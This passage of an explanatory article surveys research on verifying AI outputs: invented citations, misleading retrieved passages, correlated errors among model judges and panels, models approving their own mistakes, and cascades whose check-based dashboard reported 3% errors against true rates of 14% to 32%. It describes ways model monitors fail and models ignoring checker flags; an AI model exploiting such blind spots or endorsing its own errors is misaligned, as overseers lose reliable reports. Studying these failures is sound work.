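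An earlier report from Vals AI included CoCounsel but covered seven other tasks, such as summarising documents and extracting data. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from that part of the study. Neither report shows how often the current Westlaw and Lexis products misstate a case.

### Links to pages that never existed

Even the first test catches errors on the open web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked 53,090 web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, all with access to search. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses were dead, depending on the system. The researchers looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they counted the page as real but since removed. They counted the rest, 3% to 13% of all addresses, as invented.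 The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may once have existed.

A system with a search engine may still invent web addresses. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may write addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results, though they can't confirm it from outside. A wrapper could prevent the error by allowing only addresses that the system has opened.

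Another remedy is a small program that models can call to check their links before answering. In a test on 435 expert questions, it reduced the share of dead links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or asked for payment. In a sample of 600 such links, 11% were dead. If that share holds for each model, the true rates are one or two percentage points higher.

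How well the remedy worked also depended on the model. The smaller GPT-5-nano called the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, over as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. As in Dip and colleagues' experiment, checking did little good when the model could ignore the result. Software that deleted dead links would work regardless of what the model did, but it would leave the claims without a source.

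Rao and colleagues tested only whether the cited pages exist. A model told that its link is dead will search for one that works, and the new page may not support the sentence it already wrote. Readers would find that error harder to notice than a dead link, and nobody measured how often it happened.

### Working links, weaker support

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied the first three tests to reports by 14 models on 130 research questions. A program extracted each claim and its link and fetched the page. A model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows results for six of the eleven commercial models.

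| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The first two columns hardly predict the third. GPT-5.4 had the best links in the table, but the judge found support for fewer than half of its claims. A reader who checked whether a few links opened would have ranked it above Claude Opus 4.5.

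Onweller and colleagues found that letting two models search more made their claims less likely to be supported. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls. At every setting, links worked and pages were on topic in at least 92% of cases. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, because a model that has read more pages is more likely to confuse which information came from which page.

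The paper's third measure, called factual accuracy, measures whether the cited page supports a claim. A claim scored zero if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain. The measure therefore failed true claims that cited the wrong page and passed false claims copied faithfully from a bad one. A model making 150 calls has many more pages to mix up, so some of the decline may come from true claims with the wrong link. Wrong links are still a serious problem for a lawyer, but a different one from false claims.

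The method may also make support look worse than it is. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any it was not meant to support. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions to calibrate it. The large gaps between models scored by the same judge are probably better evidence than any single percentage.

### When the source is wrong

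A claim can match its source and still be false because the source is false. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), Setiawan tested whether three small open models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, notice this. He gave them the same questions with different sets of five passages. In one version, none of the passages contained the answer. In another, four had no answer and the fifth had a wrong one, because he had replaced the correct name or number with a plausible alternative. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn became one about Anne Archer. The right response in both versions was to decline to answer.

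When the prompt told the models to decline if the passages lacked the information, they answered at most 3% of questions with the evidence missing. With the altered passage, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3%, depending on the model and the question set. They repeated the planted error in 63% of those answers and gave the correct answer in only 3%. As Setiawan explains, the instruction is about whether the passages contain enough information, and the altered passage does. The prompt doesn't tell the models to check whether the information is correct.

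He also tried having the models reason first, and added two checks against their own memory. For both, the model also answers the question without any passages. One check rejects the original answer if the two differ. The other uses a separate small model to test whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory.

| Method | Answers given with a misleading passage | Answers given with good passages | Known answers lost with good passages |
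|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to decline | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to decline | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Reasoning first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Comparison of the two answers | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Comparison of passages with memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column covers questions the model had answered correctly under the plain instruction to decline, so the second row is zero by definition. Comparing the two answers cut errors by about two-thirds but discarded half of these correct answers. A small model's memory is often wrong, so a conflict between memory and passage is little help in deciding which to believe. Testing the passages against memory lost fewer correct answers, but it failed when the model remembered the same wrong answer that the passage contained. Setiawan treats both checks as diagnostic tools and does not recommend deploying them.

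The models were harder to fool on questions that combine facts from several passages. Swapping a name often broke the link between those facts, and Setiawan suspects that the models detected the inconsistency. False statements are harder to catch when they fit the surrounding text, as in an old price list whose pages all agree.

### When the documents are missing or irrelevant

Retrieval can also stop a model from using what it learned in training. Fasolino (*In RAG We Trust?*, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 37 different questions, mostly about well-known facts, with 147 runs per condition. Fasolino instructed the model to answer only from the retrieved passages and otherwise to reply that it lacked information.

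| Condition | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, answers from memory | 83.7% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Retrieved documents | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| True but irrelevant documents | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The model scored about six points higher without any documents. The losses with documents came on questions where the search had missed the relevant passage. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered correctly from memory, but when given the retrieved passages it replied that it didn't have enough information. When the passages were irrelevant, it declined to answer every time, although it could answer most of the questions without them.

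Retrieval lowered accuracy here, but it also reduced wrong answers from 16.3% to 10.2%. These figures are in the last column, which is what remains after subtracting the other two. Retrieval replaced some right answers and some wrong ones with refusals, much as a blocking check does.

The experiment is small, and the condition without documents needed a different instruction, so the six points are a rough estimate. The questions also favoured answering from memory. A model may be able to answer where Kaepernick played without documents, but it needs the company's page to answer a question about a phone company's late fee. An instruction to use only the documents makes more sense for the fee question than for the football question.

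### Do larger models behave the same way?

Neither Setiawan nor Fasolino tested a large model, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to one. Earlier work reviewed by Setiawan suggests that only some of the behaviour they observed also occurs in larger models. Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that the leading models of the time readily accepted a coherent false passage even when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Joren and colleagues reported in 2025 that strong models often answered when the documents were insufficient, whereas Setiawan's small models almost always declined. A larger model may therefore handle missing evidence worse, because it has more knowledge to guess from. But Su and colleagues found that a prompt urging scepticism about the documents helped capable models more than weak ones.

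More recently, Yang and colleagues found in arithmetic tests that newer models often repeated a corrupted tool result, even on problems they could solve alone. Those models could have noticed the error by solving the problem themselves, but a model can't check private facts that way. If its only document gives last year's late fee, and nothing marks it as old, a model of any size can't tell that the fee has changed.

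Catching that error requires evidence from another source. Setiawan suggests looking for agreement between passages or running a second, independent search, but he tested neither. Agreement helps only if the passages have separate origins. Five help pages that copied the $20 fee from the same old price list would agree with each other, but this month's billing records would show that customers were charged $25.

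## Can one model catch another model's mistakes?

When no rule, calculator or document can settle a question, the easiest check to add is another language model, and some systems add several. People usually expect two checks that each miss 20% of errors to miss only 4% together (20% of 20%), but this is true only if the second check is as likely to catch errors the first missed as any others.

### Why two checks miss more than 4%

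Suppose the phone company's assistant makes 100 errors, 50 easy to spot and 50 hard. A judge catches all the easy ones and has a 40% chance of missing each hard one, so it misses 20 on average. A second judge works separately but has the same chance of missing each hard error, so it also misses 20 on average. The chance that both miss a given hard error is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so the pair misses an average of 8 of the 100 errors. This is twice the 4% predicted by multiplying the judges' overall miss rates (0.2 × 0.2).

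Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived the general rule for programs that different people write to the same specification. Applied to checks, let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen check misses a particular error. If two checks are chosen separately, both miss that error with probability θ². Averaging over all the errors gives

joint miss rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

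In the example, θ is either 0 or 0.4, so it is always 0.2 away from its average of 0.2. Its variance is therefore 0.2², or 4%. Adding this to the 4% expected if the judges missed errors independently gives an 8% chance that both miss an error. The variance is zero only if every error is equally hard to catch, and Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately written programs fail independently only in that case. Even judges that share no training will miss the same errors more often than independence predicts if some errors are harder to catch than others.

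How much a second or a fifth check helps depends on how the difficulty is spread, even when the average stays at 20%:

| Difficulty of the errors | One check misses | Two checks both miss | Five checks all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error has a 20% chance of being missed | 20% | 4% | 0.03% |
| Half are always caught, half are missed 40% of the time | 20% | 8% | 0.5% |
| A fifth are always missed, the rest always caught | 20% | 20% | 20% |

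If any single check can reject an answer, each extra check also adds false alarms. A panel that votes avoids some of these, but voting helps less when the judges tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose each judge is wrong 60% of the time on a hard fifth of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, which makes 20% overall. If the errors were independent, a majority of three would be wrong 10.4% of the time. The actual figure is 15.2%, because on the hard questions the majority is wrong more often than a single judge. Five judges lower the rate to 14.3%, but larger panels raise it again. A very large panel gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, which returns the error rate to 20%.

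Two checks that work in different ways can catch more errors than two of the same kind. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* generalizes Eckhardt and Lee's model and shows that developing software versions by different methods lowers the chance that they fail together. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If the second check always caught the errors the first missed, the pair would miss nothing, even if each missed 20% alone. A judge and a program that redoes the arithmetic probably come closer to this than two judges do.

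### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers met this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

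Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two of those cases, eight failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes involved geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which will be either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all involved programs from both universities, so they didn't come from one group of classmates.

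Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and some of his former students objected for years that the problem was small, the testing was inadequate and the student programmers worked too casually. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The experiment that supposedly contradicted theirs counted faults but included no statistical test of whether the failures were independent. A NASA experiment with 20 programs did include such a test, and its results also led to the rejection of independence.

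They claimed only that the programs' failures were not independent in this application. Voting still helped. According to the reply, a single program failed in 0.07% of cases on average, and a majority of three failed in 0.004%, about a seventeenth as often. If failures had been independent, the majority would have failed in roughly 0.00015% of cases, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 20.

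### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Across a million cases, two or more of these 48 programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

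Geometry was again the main cause. One condition is whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and across several agents. Among pairs of faulty programs, 34 of 52 from the same agent system failed on exactly the same cases, as did 87 of 158 from different agent systems.

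Majority voting among three programs lowered the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. Most of this improvement probably came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting helped much less with mistakes the programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. The programs written with OpenAI's Codex never failed, so using one of those would have been better than voting. But without the reference program, a team would have had no sure way to know which program to choose.

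Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that figure fell below 30%. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the programming language or the prompt.

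### How often do models give the same wrong answer?

A checker that answers the question itself and compares the two answers misses an error when both models give the same wrong answer. If the answers differ, it rejects the first model's answer, even if both are wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, Stanford's leaderboard of 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

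Suppose the checker is also wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the checker misses 30% of the errors. If they matched only a third of the time, it would miss 17%.

Two models can give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others, or because an error in the answer key makes two correct models look as if they shared a mistake. But that wouldn't explain why some pairs match much more than others. Models agreed more on their errors when they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if different companies had built them. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and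 Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether this similarity affects a model's verdicts as a judge. To measure it, they first work out how often two models would agree by chance given their accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they in fact agree on 80%, the similarity is the excess agreement divided by the largest possible excess:

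(0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they agree completely. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of just its first choice, so a near tie between two options counts differently from a firm preference.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to hard questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. Preventing a model from judging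 its own answers therefore doesn't remove the bias, because the judge may still be a similar model.

In a further comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers, and harder questions explained little of the trend. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The study also shows only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

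### Panels of judges

If two judges share errors, a larger panel contains less evidence than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses this as the number of independent votes that would be worth as much as the panel. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, that number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the number above 2.6.

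The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 of the 1,000 items, they were wrong 29 times. Giving more weight to the better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panels and panels with independent errors.

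People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be readings that differ from the majority's. Comparing a panel with its best member is also somewhat unfair to the panel, because finding the best member takes questions with known answers. A team without them might have picked the worst judge, which was right only 64% of the time.

Other panels give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten open models is equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. Two judges trained identically except for the random seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. Using a different model therefore lowered the correlation but left more than half of it.

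### When a model checks its own work

Having a model review its own answer is the cheapest check, but it is also the one most likely to repeat the error. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with six small open models that answered questions about medical images. In a fresh session, each model then saw an image, the question and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

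A model that accepts its own wrong answers could simply be accepting almost anything. Jin and colleagues therefore had each of six models judge wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each error was, they found that for every model, the odds of accepting an error were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. At those odds, a model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

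The proposed answer may bias the judge, but hiding it didn't remove the difficulty that had caused the mistake. When the models solved the question again without seeing that answer, they repeated the original error or gave a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases. The models may also barely use the image. When given a similar image instead, they still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers they had accepted before, but also 70% of the right ones, so dependence on the image didn't distinguish correct acceptances from mistaken ones.

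Asking a narrower question worked better. The model first answers again without seeing the proposed answer. If the two answers differ, it turns the difference into a question about a visible detail in the image, such as which side a shadow is on. A fresh session then checks that detail without knowing either answer, and the result decides whether the model's original acceptance of the proposed answer stands. In a first test, this overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones. A fuller version accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best method that only hid the proposed answer. The model and the image stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from asking for a specific observation.

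Accepting a wrong answer does more damage when the verdict is used in another attempt. After a loop of five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong and had been accepted, depending on the set of questions, and at most 5.9% had been corrected. The models were small and the task was hard, and they accepted wrong answers less often on everyday images, by 22 to 34 percentage points, so these figures don't transfer to a model reading phone bills.

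A model that checks its own work may also apply one standard when it writes and another when it judges. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 491 concepts from subjects such as medicine and finance. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers it. In others, it gives an example of a concept and later judges whether the example fits. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging a single example they had given and 0.60 when judging a list of them.

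Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models repeated more of a set of medical mistakes confirmed by physicians, even after allowing for general accuracy. A model that misunderstands a symptom in the same way every time will give bad advice and then approve it. The comparison covers only ten models and doesn't show that consistency causes the mistakes, but it is enough to show that a model's later approval of its own answer is poor evidence that the answer is right. Consistency still seems desirable in a checker, because an inconsistent model can reject sound work or pass work that breaks its own earlier rule.

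### A stronger checker

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes the best recent case for model judges. Small open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, answered each mathematics problem four times. If all four answers agreed, the system returned that answer. Otherwise, a checker compared them and either chose one or kept the majority answer. It couldn't add an answer of its own.

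The researchers changed only the checker, keeping the candidates, the prompt and the selection rule fixed. The checker was either the model that had written the answers or gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model from OpenAI. Over 2,918 cases, gpt-oss-120b made 148 fixes and 4 breaks compared with the majority vote, while the solvers checking themselves made 79 fixes and 157 breaks.

| Accuracy | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (competition problems) | JEEBench (Indian engineering entrance exam) |
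|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of four answers | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Solver checks itself, structured prompt | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Larger model checks, structured prompt | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Larger model checks, free-form | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| At least one of the four answers is right | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

Agrawal and colleagues intended the structured prompt to be their main contribution. It made the checker quote each fact a solution relied on, mark whether the solution used it correctly, and list the conditions the method required. Asking the same checker to reason freely and pick an answer worked better on all three sets and used less computing. This simpler approach made 264 fixes and 6 breaks in total. Most of the structured prompt's failures were cases where the checker approved no candidate. With that prompt, it passed only 25% of the right candidates on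 JEEBench, compared with 87% on GSM8K, and the researchers could not establish why.

The self-checks failed for a different reason. In one problem, a customer paid $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. The solver quoted that sentence word for word, then approved a solution that charged for every mowing. Requiring a quotation didn't help because the solver had found the relevant fact but misapplied it.

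Whether a checker's verdict should overturn a vote depends on the likelihood ratio used earlier, which is how many times as likely the checker is to approve a right answer as a wrong one. On GSM8K, an answer with one vote out of four was right 9.7% of the time (odds of about 0.11 to 1), and an answer with three votes was right 77.8% of the time (3.5 to 1). Choosing the one-vote answer is therefore justified only if the ratio is above about 32. When the votes split 2–1–1, the ratio must exceed about 10 to justify choosing a single-vote answer, and in a tie any ratio above 1 is enough.

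The solvers' approvals of their own answers had a ratio of only 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, which was enough only to break a tie. The larger model's ratio was 47.5 on GSM8K, 11.8 on MATH-500 and 48.9 on JEEBench. Most of the votes it overturned were close, so little evidence was needed to overturn them.

The larger checker had also helped to vet the altered problems that made up half of the test, which may have given it an advantage. On the original problems alone, it still fixed 67 answers and broke only 1. A more serious limit is that the system called the checker only when the four answers differed. On JEEBench, 46% of the unanimous answers were wrong and went unchecked. Four answers from one model are another panel with correlated errors, so their agreement was a poor reason to skip the check.

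### Capability, training or evidence?

The larger model in this experiment was more capable than the solvers, but it also came from a different family and had a different kind of training. Agrawal and colleagues say they can't tell which of these differences mattered. They also didn't measure how well the larger model answers the original problems by itself. If it beat the solvers and checker combined, the only reason to use it as a checker would be lower cost.

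Kim and colleagues give a separate reason to want a checker that is more capable than the model it checks. They used the most accurate model from each developer as the answer key and compared the resulting scores with the real ones. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it got wrong. A weaker checker used this way will therefore raise false alarms about a stronger model's correct answers. But greater capability didn't remove shared errors. The judges also overrated weaker models, especially those from the same developer, by approving mistakes they had in common. And a company that already uses the strongest available model has no stronger model to check it with.

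There is more direct evidence for using a checker with different training. Lu and colleagues found that a check helped most when the answering model and the checker came from different families, less when they came from the same family, and least when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. The benefit of checking shrank steadily as the two models' answers became more alike, and it was larger in mathematics and logic than in tasks that depend on knowing facts. The self-checking result fits the medical image study, where each model was most lenient towards its own mistakes.

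However, judges with different designs can still make similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another class of judge, decision models, from two vendors. The two classes' errors were correlated. Possible reasons include overlapping training, a shared tendency to read the grading rules literally, and disagreement among the people who set the correct grades, but the data can't distinguish between them. If the trend Goel and colleagues found has continued since 2024, using a different developer's model also adds less variety than it used to.

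Giving the checker different evidence has the clearest support, because some experiments changed the evidence but kept the same checker. In Dip and colleagues' counting tasks, a judge that could block answers stopped most of the wrong ones only when it also had the results of a consistency test.

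## What do cascades save, and which errors do they hide?

In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, the larger model worked only on questions where the small model's four answers disagreed. A cascade saves money in the same way, by calling an expensive model only when a check flags the cheap model's answer. The check determines both how much the company pays and which errors reach the user. A check that misses many errors makes the system cheaper to run, and the system also looks more accurate if the same check is used to count its errors.

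### How a cascade works

After the cheap model answers, the system computes an acceptance signal, an estimate of whether the answer is right. If the signal reaches a threshold the developer set, the user gets that answer. Otherwise the system escalates the question to the expensive model.

The signal can come from the model's stated confidence, the agreement among several answers to the same question, a judge's verdict, or the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tests only small trained predictors and signals based on those probabilities, because the others need extra model calls, which add to the cost. The cheap model can also judge its own answer, but *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cites a test in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors, though they caught the same errors when someone else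 presented them.

A router, by contrast, chooses the model before any answer exists. The operator pays for one answer and the user waits for only one, but the router has to estimate the difficulty from the question alone. "How much do I owe this month?" looks easy, so a router might send it to the cheap model even if the customer has just changed plans. A cascade could ask the cheap model three times, get $50, $60 and $50, and escalate to the expensive model because the answers differ. The operator then pays for the three cheap answers as well as the expensive one.

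*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made language-model cascades popular. It reported that fees for commercial models differed by up to 100 times. Its system learned which models to call, and a small trained scorer decided whether to accept each answer. The system matched the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost, or beat GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) reports a saving of more than 50% for AutoMix, a later system in which the model checks its own answers.

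Recent systems have stronger baselines to beat. *RLCascadeRouter (2026)*, which uses reinforcement learning to combine routing with a cascade, cost less than the best earlier system at about the same performance, by 34.0% at a medium performance level and 20.8% at a high one. It also scored 2.17 points higher than GPT-5 alone at 31.6% lower cost.

### What each question costs

A cascade pays for the cheap model and the check on every question, and for the expensive model only on the share it escalates:

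cost per question = cheap model + check + escalation share × expensive model

Suppose the cheap model, the check and the expensive model cost 1, 3 and 20 units per question. If the system escalates 20% of questions, the average cost is 1 + 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 units, compared with 20 for always using the expensive model. At 46% escalation the average is 13.2 units, and at 80% it is 20, so the system saves nothing. The cost of the check matters just as much, because every question incurs it. At 20% escalation, a check that cost 15 units would also eliminate the saving.

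Escalated questions may also be longer than the rest. In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) consider a router that sends 2% of requests to a model that costs 25 times as much per token. If all requests are the same length, the bill falls to about a seventeenth of what the expensive model would cost alone. If those 2% use 100 times as many tokens as the others, the bill falls by only about a third.

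### What a cheap check lets through

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how many of a cheap model's errors a cascade would let through. They used mathematics problems with known answers, which the check did not see. On school mathematics, they kept GPT-4o mini as the check and used versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters as the cheap model. The missed-error rate rose from 12% for the smallest model to 55% at 14 billion parameters. It then levelled off, and the differences among the three largest models were within the margin of error.

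Rajput and colleagues attribute the higher missed-error rate to stronger models making subtler mistakes, which fits what Zhou and colleagues found with other models. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so a higher missed-error rate does not necessarily mean more wrong answers in total.

The researchers then gave 200 harder problems to a cheap model with 7 billion parameters and compared different models as checkers of its answers. The cheap model got 39% of the problems wrong. GPT-4o mini missed 42% of those errors, while GPT-4.1 missed about 5% and GPT-5 mini about 9%. GPT-4.1 also rejected 46% of all the answers, so the cascade would have had to run the expensive model on nearly half of the problems.

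Judging by Rajput and colleagues' figures, most of the expense came from giving hard problems to a model that got about two in five of them wrong. They conclude instead that the stronger check, GPT-4.1, cancels the saving by rejecting too many answers. Of the 200 answers, 78 were wrong and GPT-4.1 caught about 74 of them, so only about 18 of its 92 rejections were false alarms. A perfect check would still have escalated 39% of the problems. At the example prices that costs 11.8 units, not much less than the 13.2 for GPT-4.1's escalation rate.

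The escalation rate leaves out the cost of the stronger check, which has to read every answer. If the check costs 8 units instead of 3, the average cost at 46% escalation rises to 18.2 units, and the cascade saves only 9%. In return, missed errors reach the user on 2% of all problems, down from about 16%. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

All of these models are old by now, and the tests cover only mathematics. Each missed-error rate is also based on fairly few wrong answers, roughly 70 to 170.

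The school mathematics results may also overstate how many errors the checks missed. Even the strongest cheap models had around 70 of 300 problems marked wrong, which is a lot for models of that size. Rajput and colleagues marked these answers by exact match, which can reject a right answer in an unexpected form. A check that accepted such an answer would then appear to have missed an error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 responses that automatic checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct.

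### Why the dashboard showed 3%

Each escalation also produces a correct, or at least better, answer to a question the cheap model got wrong. Rajput and colleagues tried to use these answers to make the cascade cheaper over time. In each round, the cheap model, which had 7 billion parameters, answered new school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o mini checked its answers. Another model replaced the rejected answers, and the researchers retrained the cheap model on the replacements. If this worked, the cheap model would make fewer errors and the system would escalate fewer questions.

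The dashboard showed the check's own estimate of the error rate among delivered answers. That estimate stayed near 3% in every round, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. In a comparison without retraining, the true rate stayed near 13%, so the retraining had made the model worse.

This result comes from a single training run, and another could go differently. Some of the gap may also come from the marking, because further retraining eventually broke the model's output format, and exact matching counts badly formatted answers as wrong. But even if 38.5% of the answers marked wrong were correct, as in the audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, the lowest true error rate would still be about 9%, three times the dashboard's figure.

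The dashboard could not have revealed the problem because it used the same check that had caused it. The check had already accepted the cheap model's answers and would accept them again with the same settings, so only the replacements could raise the estimate.

The escalation rate is no better as a measure of errors. It depends on the model's error rate e, the missed-error rate m and the false-alarm rate f:

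escalation rate = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f

The company can see the left side but none of the three rates on the right. Suppose the phone company's cheap model gets 200 of 1,000 billing questions wrong, and the check misses 30% of wrong answers and rejects 7.5% of right ones. The check then rejects 140 wrong answers and 60 right ones, for an escalation rate of 20%, and lets 60 wrong answers through. After a model update, the escalation rate falls to 15%. The table shows two possible reasons.

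| Per 1,000 questions | The model makes fewer errors | The model's errors are harder to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the cheap model | 120 | 200 |
| Missed-error rate | 30% | 55% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 84 | 90 |
| Right answers rejected | 66 | 60 |
| Escalation rate | 15% | 15% |
| Errors the check misses | 36 | 110 |

Either way, the cost falls from 8.0 to 7.0 units per question and the dashboard shows an improvement, but in the second case the number of missed errors has nearly doubled. To tell the two cases apart, the company needs another source of correct answers, such as people who mark a sample of the answers the check accepted.

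### Training on the check's verdicts

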